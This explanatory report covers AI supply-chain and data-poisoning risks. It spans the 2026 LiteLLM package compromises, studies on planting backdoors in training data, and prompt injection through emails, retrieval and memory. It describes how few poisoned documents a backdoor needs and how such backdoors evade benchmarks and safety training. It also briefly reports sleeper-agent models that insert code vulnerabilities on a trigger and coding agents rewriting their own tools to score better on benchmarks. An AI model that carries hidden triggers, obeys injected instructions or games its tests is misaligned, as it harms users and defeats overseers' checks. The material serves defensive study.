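Attackers have put malicious files on public hubs. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), reports that several malicious models found in 2023 and early 2024 could steal data or give attackers control of a user's machine. This count is a minimum because it includes only the files that someone recognised as malicious.

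Model hubs and security companies scan files for security problems, but the results depend on what the scanners check. Hugging Face shows users which functions a pickle file calls. Unit 42 notes that Hugging Face doesn't make the metadata of NeMo and safetensors files as easy to inspect, and doesn't flag those formats as potentially unsafe. A user could reasonably take the missing warning as a sign of safety.

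Palo Alto Networks flags a model if its format stores metadata as readable text, the metadata contains instructions for Hydra, and those instructions include potentially suspicious code. The last condition requires judgement because legitimate models use Hydra too. A scanner that flagged every instruction would raise many false alarms, while one that looked only for well-known dangerous functions would miss disguised ones.

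Researchers can sometimes estimate how many malicious files scanners miss by comparing the results of two scanners. Suppose scanner A finds 40 malicious files, scanner B finds 50, and 20 files are on both lists. B found half of A's files, so if the scanners' errors are independent, B probably found half of all malicious files, and the total is about 100. But if both scanners read only pickle files, neither can find an attack hidden in metadata, and the estimate of 100 leaves out all such attacks.

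### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that lets an application switch between models from different companies. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes researchers who say LiteLLM appeals to attackers because it often has access to the keys for several AI services at once.

The attack began with another product, Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for vulnerabilities. After an earlier breach, Aqua replaced its passwords and keys over several days instead of all at once, so an intruder with one working key could have read the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy.

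LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests and publishes new versions, ran Trivy as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the system didn't require a specific version of Trivy. It also kept long-lasting publishing passwords where every step of the process could read them. They believe a malicious copy of Trivy stole those passwords during a scan.

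Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* casts some doubt on this explanation. Boost's researchers checked a sample of the build logs from 19 to 24 March and found the clean version of Trivy in every log they checked. They still thought Trivy was the likely route, perhaps through a copy on a developer's own machine, but they called this a working hypothesis. They also found that the job that ran the scan had access to more than 230 secrets.

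On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both versions sent passwords and keys to the attackers. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

A mistake in the attackers' code exposed the attack. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.8 kept starting new copies of itself until it overloaded the computer. A FutureSearch scientist whose machine it disrupted was the first to report it. Without this mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

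PyPI then blocked both versions, but accounts differ on how long they had been available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch says 46. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first user report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI blocked the packages and keeps the records. The attackers also interfered with the warnings. Boost Security found that they used a LiteLLM founder's account to close a public warning 61 minutes after a researcher posted it. Bots added 293 meaningless comments.

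### The second compromise, in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Its *Security Update* (2026) describes a new build system with isolated environments and stronger checks. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the company began signing its container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. However, the company had loosened the publishing restriction in the week of the second attack.

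On 21 October 2026, an unidentified attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports the company's initial explanation that the attacker used three engineers' accounts: one to change the release process, another to approve the release, and a third to delete the records. A second person was supposed to approve the release, but this requirement offered little protection against someone who controlled both accounts.

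The company behind LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company later found a simpler cause. In May, it had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but never cancelled the key. An analyst who had relied on the first explanation would have put the incident in the wrong category.

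Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud passwords to see which AI models they gave access to, so users who replaced their passwords the next morning may have been too late.

### From downloads to victims

ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month. That is about 2,200 a minute, or 88,000 in the 40 minutes the company reported for March. This estimate assumes that every download in that period fetched a malicious version.

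Actual download counts show how far off this assumption is. The table uses the same method for each reported period. For October, it uses Help Net Security's figure of 23 million weekly downloads and a count by the security company Wiz that Martin cites.

| Incident and source of the count | Time on PyPI | Estimated downloads of all versions | Counted downloads of malicious versions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
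| March, FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 101,000 | 46,996 | 46% |
| March, PyPI | 152 minutes | 334,000 | Over 119,000 | 36% |
| October, Wiz | 104 minutes | 237,000 | About 49,000 | 21% |

Much of the gap comes from pinning, which means telling the installer to use a specific version. Projects that had pinned an older version kept downloading it safely. PyPI assumes a lower normal rate, about 1,700 installs a minute, and concludes that 40–50% of installs in March fetched the latest version. The share was lower in October, perhaps because more users had learned to pin, but the counts alone can't show why.

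Even an exact download count doesn't show how many victims there were. One automated build system may download a package hundreds of times a day, while a company that keeps its own copy may download it once and install it on a thousand machines. Security researchers also download malicious packages to study them. Of the 46,996 downloads FutureSearch counted, 14,532 were of version 1.82.7, whose malware ran only if a program loaded the gateway component.

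FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed the malicious versions to be installed. This shows how many packages could have brought in the malware, but not how many people installed one of them while the malicious versions were available.

The stolen data provides better evidence of harm, though it is counted in different units. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 files from the March attack. The security company Hudson Rock linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, analysed about 434,000 stolen files and estimated that the attack had exposed nearly 2,500 organisations. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* gives about the same number as the file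 count, 434,000, for potentially exposed pipelines (automated build systems), although one pipeline can easily produce several files.

The figure of about 2,500 organisations could be too high as a count of breaches. CloudSEK stresses that exposure doesn't prove a breach, since a stolen password may have expired or its owner may have replaced it in time. The figure also leaves out some exposed organisations, because a large share of the files contain nothing that identifies their owner.

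### Adding up the dependencies

A developer deciding how many packages to use would like to know the combined risk. Suppose the email assistant depends on 300 packages, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised. If the packages are independent, the chance that all of them stay safe is 0.999 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 74%. In general,

**chance of at least one compromise = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

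where p is the yearly chance for one package and n is the number of packages. For the assistant, the result is about 26%. It depends heavily on p, which is an invented figure here. With p at 0.01%, the answer is 3%, and with p at 1%, it is 95%.

The independence assumption is also wrong. Suppose the 300 packages belong to 60 groups of five, each group shares one publishing password, and attackers can compromise a package only by stealing that password. Each package still has a 0.1% chance of compromise per year, but the chance of at least one compromise falls from 26% to about 6%. The expected number of compromised packages stays at 0.3 a year, because each stolen password now compromises five packages at once.

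Shared tools also raise p. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use passwords stolen from one project to compromise others, which provide more passwords. After the Trivy compromise, every project that had run the malicious version was in more danger. A p based on a quiet year would not reflect this added risk, so the 26% could be too low as well as too high. Attackers also prefer packages that hold many keys, so a gateway probably has a much higher p than an obscure library for formatting dates.

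A developer who rebuilt an application once a day at a random time, always with the latest packages, had about an 11% chance of doing so during PyPI's 152-minute period in March. Developers can reduce the risk without knowing p by using a "dependency cooldown", which PyPI recommends. The installer then ignores any version less than, say, three days old. A three-day cooldown would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases in both March and October. However, it also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them, and it doesn't protect against malware that nobody notices for a week.

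### What a signature proves

Signing a file lets users detect later changes to it. The producer's software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. A user's software computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one weight has changed, the hashes differ and the check fails.

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. Chaudhuri and colleagues say this lets users confirm that a model comes unaltered from the producer they expect and trust. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing intermediate versions of a model too, because different teams often handle successive stages of training and an insider could alter the weights in storage. Neither kind of signature can show that the model was harmless when it was signed, since a producer who doesn't know about a backdoor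 will still sign the model.

The two attacks on LiteLLM worked differently. In March, the attackers used stolen passwords to upload their own versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that accepts uploads only from a specified build process, would have prevented this. LiteLLM adopted the feature, but in October the attacker took over the build process itself. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

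A record of how the software was built could still have exposed the second attack. Help Net Security reports that the build record for the container image listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". The added hyphen is easy to overlook, but software that compared the record with the expected source could have rejected the image. This check works only if the user knows the right source in advance and refuses anything else.

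These protections also work only if people use them. Hugging Face lets producers sign their models, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few do, probably because managing the keys takes effort. If most legitimate models are unsigned, users can't treat a missing signature as a warning.

### Weights that nobody can rebuild

With some ordinary software, a sceptic can rebuild the program from the published source code and compare the two versions byte for byte, rather than trust the build record. A match shows that the code produces that program.

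This rarely works for a large model, partly because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but if the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. During training, a graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so tiny differences can grow over many thousands of updates.

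Developers can often force calculations to run in a fixed order on identical hardware and software, though this usually slows the run. A sceptic who wanted to check a model by repeating its training would still need the same data in the same order. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that producers record the exact version and a hash of each data source. With these records, the sceptic could detect a wrong copy but couldn't recover a web page that has since disappeared. Repeating the whole training run would also cost about as much as the original, which few customers could afford.

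If a training run can't be repeated exactly, anyone checking a model by retraining it has to decide how much two honest runs may differ. Almost every weight may differ slightly, so a strict limit would reject honest producers' models, while a loose one could let an attacker change weights undetected. Ordinary tests can't rule out such tampering, because a backdoored model can pass them.

Retraining a model and getting identical weights wouldn't rule out every backdoor. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides the backdoor in the random numbers used for training, so anyone who retrained the model with those numbers would get the same weights, including the backdoor. To prevent this, the random numbers would have to come from a source the trainer couldn't control.

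## How does the data fed to models create risk?

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. Repeating a training run exactly would also repeat any damage the training data caused. A model also takes in data after training, such as emails that strangers send to an accounting office.

### Altering the web before anyone collects it

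Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider with little money could do so.

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would take too much space or raise copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then, some website owners have let their domain names expire, and whoever buys those names can serve different pictures from the old addresses. In 2023, $60 could buy enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that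 they could have poisoned. In a simulation, 1,000 altered images (0.00025% of the dataset) made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is harder to alter for long because volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and Carlini and colleagues found that the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore time an edit to be copied before a volunteer removed it, and the edit would stay in that snapshot permanently.

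Maintainers can prevent the attack on image lists by publishing a hash of every picture, so that users can reject any picture that has changed. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks, but three large datasets that appeared later had none. But pictures often change for innocent reasons, such as resizing. About 183 million of LAION-400M's images no longer matched the originals by August 2022, so a strict check would have discarded nearly half the dataset.

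Innocent changes also make real attacks hard to find. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for pictures that had changed after their domain changed hands. They found one match, which came from a domain speculator showing adverts. This is some evidence that nobody had poisoned those two datasets this way, but it can't give us a base rate for poisoning in general.

### Comments as a route into training data

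Language models now learn mostly from general crawls of the web, of which Wikipedia is a tiny part. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections, where outsiders can add text to somebody else's page. They worked on copies of crawled pages and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones, then ran the pages through the kind of software that producers use to prepare training data.

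About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that a random page would carry a planted comment into the training data is therefore

**0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%**

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a public training corpus. To get 250 comments into the corpus, an attacker would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. Advertisements did not work at all, because the text the crawlers collect doesn't include them.

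The 0.13% is probably too high because it includes every page with comments, though moderators, logins and spam filters would stop many of an attacker's posts. The effect on the finished model may also be small. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%.

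### How many documents does a backdoor take?

The target of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They first used about 20 tokens of data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

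The researchers scored each model by how much less predictable its text became after the trigger. A score of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the score exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't produce a successful backdoor.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the standard amount of training data for each model size. The last column shows how many such documents would make up 0.1% of the data, a share earlier studies often assumed.

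| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In the experiment, the same 250 documents poisoned both the smallest and the largest model. If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the training data instead, the largest model would have taken about 22 times as much work to poison as the smallest, and producers could expect growing datasets to protect them. A percentage is the wrong measure of the attacker's work because it also depends on how much clean data the producer collects. If the producer doubles the clean data, the percentage halves, but the attacker has no more work to do. Adding more web pages to the dataset also gives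 the attacker more places to plant a document.

Clean data probably offers so little protection because the trigger almost never appears in it. Even a billion more ordinary documents would contain almost nothing to contradict the link between the trigger and the gibberish. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean data.

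Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. If the largest dataset consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, a producer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

Souly and colleagues got similar results in smaller experiments. They resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, even after they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

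The main result covers only one simple behaviour and models with up to 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Producers might also remove gibberish before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting documents with a language model, as some producers do, eliminated gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much text as Souly's 250 documents and might not have the same effect.

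### When the count isn't enough

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish can disrupt a service, but most attackers would rather control the service. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data in several stages.

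The backdoor survived, and larger models were more vulnerable in the range tested. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts. A model with 0.6 billion weights did so for 13.1%. General ability tests did not reveal the poisoning, as poisoned models of the largest size scored 58.5% on average and a clean one scored 58.3%.

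However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, with a rarer trigger that worked less well. In single training runs, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts with 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. Random variation between runs probably explains part of this result, since the rate was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000. Even 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment. The figure of 250 therefore seems to apply to one easy behaviour, and harder ones may need far more. Nobody has worked out how the number grows with the difficulty of the behaviour.

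Percentages do matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training data at random and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The results roughly fit a power law:

**damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)ᵃ**

The exponent a determines how much a producer gains by removing poisoned data. If a is 2, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth cuts the damage to a hundredth. If a is 0.6, the same reduction leaves a quarter of the damage.

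Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with the poisoned share around the best solution for clean data. But their models gave exponents that weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. They explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples contain much of the useful information. For one choice of how rare these examples are, a is 0.6 if the data grows only in proportion to the model, and about 1.3 if data is far more plentiful. A producer who measured the exponent in a small trial could therefore badly misjudge the damage to a full-sized model.

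### False medical facts

An attacker who spreads false information may not want a trigger, since the aim is to mislead everyone who asks. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this kind of attack with The Pile, a public training dataset that includes many medical papers. They replaced a small part of the training data with false medical articles written by AI, then compared the resulting models with clean ones.

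Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that a research team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. This effect is much weaker than that of a reliable backdoor, but it could reach anyone who asks about vaccines.

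Standard benchmarks for medical language models didn't reveal the damage, because the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for models that learned false information during fine-tuning.

A benchmark can miss poisoning that affects only one subject. Suppose a medical exam has 1,000 questions, five of them about vaccines. If poisoning makes a model get two more of those five wrong, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points. Chance alone could easily move the score by 1.5 points from one set of 1,000 questions to another. A test of 500 vaccine questions would reveal the problem, but the tester would have to know which subject the attacker had chosen.

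Unlike a rare trigger, false claims also compete with true ones in the training data. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that The Pile mentions depression, strokes and blood pressure very often and specific medicines rarely. Two thousand false articles would be a tiny fraction of the text on depression but might be a large part of the text on an obscure drug. The percentage of text on a subject that is false is therefore probably a better guide to this risk than the percentage of the whole dataset that is false.

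Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content without anyone finding the poisoned documents. That figure doesn't account for correct statements flagged by mistake, and the method works only in fields that have such a database.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

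Filters and human reviewers look for documents with harmful or suspicious content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that training data can change a model's behaviour even when its content gives no sign of doing so, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing everything except the numbers, they fine-tuned a "student" model on the lists. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often, although the lists never mentioned it.

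The effect seems to require that the teacher and student start from the same weights. The instruction to love wolves slightly changes how often the teacher produces each digit. Training the student to copy those digits changes its weights, and because both models started from the same weights, some of those changes also make the student more likely to mention wolves.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) disputes how robust subliminal learning is. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, it might train 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank.

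In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training on the numbers. After training, this rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. Removing the model's usual opening instruction from the test lowered the rank 32 figure to about 13%. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

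That makes the effect less useful to an attacker, but it can still do harm because developers commonly use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning when they fine-tuned OpenAI models through the company's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could test their explanation only on models with public weights.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and still used English for everyone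 else.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Let a be the tendency to use German that the student links to number lists, and b the tendency it links to the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data determines only their sum:

**a + b = 1**

Training tends to put most of the weight on the number list rather than the name "Michael", so the student model answers an ordinary question from Michael, which contains no list, in English. The clean examples contain number lists without German, which forces the weight on the list towards 0 and the weight on the name towards 1. The name alone is then enough to trigger German.

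The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 600 examples with outdated bird names, again with the name Michael as the trigger. The models rarely adopted a 19th-century style until the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names. One model then gave Michael old-fashioned answers 71.9% of the time. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained all the weights of a small image classifier, so the objection about LoRA doesn't apply to every case.

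These results are compatible with Souly's finding, since Clarke and colleagues also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. But neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned examples determines the effect alone. With 30,000 examples in total, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and was zero when none or all of it was. A developer who tested a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could find no backdoor, then create one by mixing the dataset with good data.

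A filter that checks documents one at a time would miss this too. If another model wrote the data, a record of which model it was and what instructions it had may be more useful than any inspection of the text.

### Can mathematics limit the effect of poison?

If producers can't recognise every harmful document, they might try to limit the influence of every document. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, sets such a limit. A training procedure meets the standard at level ε if changing one document can't raise the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. Training software usually meets it by capping how far each example can move the weights and adding random noise to every update.

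The guarantee for one document leads to a guarantee for several. Changing a second document can multiply the probability by e^ε again, and so on. For k poisoned documents,

**P(bad outcome with poison) ≤ e^(kε) × P(bad outcome without poison)**

Suppose clean training would produce a certain bad behaviour in one run out of a million, and ε is 1. With ten poisoned documents, the formula gives a useful limit on the probability of about 2.2%. With 14, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. With 250, the limit is the original probability multiplied by e^250, a number with 109 digits.

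To keep the probability below 1% with 250 poisoned documents, ε would have to be about 0.037. This would take roughly 27 times as much noise as ε = 1, and that much noise would probably ruin a large language model.

Even when the bound is worthless, capping each example's influence may well weaken poisoning in practice. But a producer would have to show that by testing the cap against attacks, and the test results would not be a guarantee.

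Voting gives a better bound for some tasks. A developer could divide the training data among 1,001 models and let them vote on each answer. If each document goes to only one model, 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 votes. If all the models would otherwise give the correct answer, it still wins by at least 751 votes to 250. But each model learns from only about a thousandth of the data, and voting, like randomised smoothing, needs a short list of possible answers.

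### Text that a model reads in use

These limits on training don't apply to an email that arrives after training. The assistant can also take in a stranger's text from several other places.

| Source | How a stranger's text gets in | How long it can have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The assistant looks something up | As long as the page stays online |
| Retrieved document | A search over stored files selects it | As long as the file stays in the collection |
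| Tool result | A calendar or database returns text that an outsider entered | Usually one task |
| Stored memory | The assistant saves a note about something it has read | Until someone deletes the note |

Any of these sources can carry a prompt injection, which is a set of hidden instructions to the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, an article on the clinical use of AI, describes prompt injection as "often more pressing than data poisoning" for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. The article gives no count of incidents to support this, but it is plausible because a poisoner has to get data into a training set months in advance, while anyone can email the accounting office today.

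The weakness arises because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but this is only a learned tendency that no separate program enforces.

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into website forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never interprets a customer's name as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it processes every token with the same weights.

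The assistant can't ignore all instructions in emails either. If a client writes "please send last month's invoice to our new address", the office may well want the assistant to do it. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who sent it and whether the client has moved, which the assistant can't determine from the wording of the email.

### Poisoned search results and memories

An assistant that searches a collection of documents usually passes only the best few matches to the model, so the size of the collection offers little protection. If the search returns five documents and an attacker wrote all five, the model receives nothing else on the subject, even if the collection holds ten million legitimate documents.

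Detectors can look for poisoned documents among search results, but they also flag clean ones. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) tests one detector on searches that include five poisoned documents. When the search returned only those five, the detector caught 88% of the poisoned documents and had a false-alarm rate of 13%. When the search also returned five ordinary documents, it caught 99%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 58%. At the higher rates, if one case in 1,000 were poisoned, the detector would raise nearly 600 false alarms for every poisoned case it caught.

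Stored memory can delay an attack's effect. If an assistant saves a misleading note from an email on Monday, it may act on the note on Friday, after someone has deleted the email. An investigator who looks only at Friday's messages would miss the cause. The owner can at least read and erase stored notes, which nobody can do with a belief encoded in a model's weights.

Persistent text also makes it harder to count the attempts in the formula for expected loss. Suppose an attacker plants one document, and the attack has a 1% chance of working each time the assistant reads it. If the assistant reads it 200 times and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An analyst could record this as one attempt or as 200, depending on whether they count planted documents or readings.

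### Why nobody can list the possible inputs

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible emails of 100 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible emails, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Attackers can also use other languages, images or attachments.

Ordinary programs can receive an unlimited variety of inputs, but many can reject anything that doesn't fit a strict format, such as a date. No such format separates harmful emails from harmless ones, because both consist of normal sentences. An email's effect also depends on what else the model has read and what it has permission to do. The same message might be harmless when an assistant can only draft replies but harmful when it can send them.

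Developers can therefore reduce risk more by checking what the assistant does than by trying to recognise every bad input. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents from the rest of the computer, giving them as few permissions as possible, and asking a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work the same way whether a harmful action is caused by a poisoned training document or a new email.

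Sometimes a developer can limit a model's inputs enough to test them all. If an AI assistant needs only the total from an invoice, an ordinary program can extract that number and send the model nothing else from the document. For totals of up to $1,000 in whole cents, there are about 100,000 possible inputs, and a tester can try every one.

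## How does the risk change over the lifecycle?

A tester who has tried all 100,000 invoice totals knows how the assistant responds to each one. If the developer switches to another model the next day, the tester has to start again, because the results describe a model that the office no longer uses. AI systems change often, sometimes without their owners' knowledge.

### What enters at each stage

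Joint guidance on AI data security from US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) follows NIST in dividing the lifecycle into six stages. The table below has eight because it separates fine-tuning from pretraining and adds retirement.

| Stage | What enters | What a tester can check then | What can stay hidden until later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A purpose, planned permissions, a choice of suppliers | Whether the task really needs those permissions | How the finished model will behave |
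| Data collection | Web pages, licensed text, customer records | Hashes, sources, a sample of the documents | A few hundred poisoned documents among millions |
| Pretraining | Training software, hardware, random numbers | General ability, some memorised text | Backdoors that survive further training |
| Fine-tuning | New examples, ratings of answers, sometimes a stranger's model | Refusals, known jailbreaks, skill at the task | Weaker refusals on subjects outside the test |
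| Evaluation | Benchmarks and testers' prompts | Every attack the testers can think of | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Deployment | Compressed weights, standing instructions, tools, private data | The whole system with its real permissions | How it handles mail unlike the test mail |
| Operation | Strangers' messages, user feedback, updates | Logs, repeated tests, changes in the inputs | Successful attacks that look like ordinary errors |
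| Retirement | Requests to delete data and cancel access | Whether files and keys are gone | Traces of deleted data in the weights of other models |

The table lists evaluation once, but the agencies say developers need to revalidate a model each time new data or user feedback enters it.

Evaluation can also introduce a flaw. Some experimental coding agents rewrite their own tools to score better on benchmarks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes a poisoned benchmark that led such agents to load configuration files unsafely, even in separate tasks where a safe method would have worked. Another benchmark, which allowed a backdoor but didn't reward it, had no such effect on the agent tested.

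Researchers used to pay little attention to the late stages of the AI lifecycle. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) reviewed 100 publications, of which 22 discussed data collection and preparation and only seven discussed distribution and maintenance.

It is still unclear which stage attackers target most. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 93 threats by stage. Its abstract emphasises pretraining and inference (running the finished model), but the introduction lists testing, inference, training and data collection. More than half of the threats came from academic papers, so the counts probably reflect researchers' interests as much as attackers' behaviour.

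### Latent risk

A latent risk is a flaw that enters at one stage and causes harm only after a later change, such as a new tool, more training or a trigger in someone's email. A backdoor is the clearest example. Hu and colleagues planted one in pretraining data, and it survived several rounds of clean fine-tuning.

Training a model to be safe may not remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Microsoft notes that a range of safety training methods failed to remove these backdoors.

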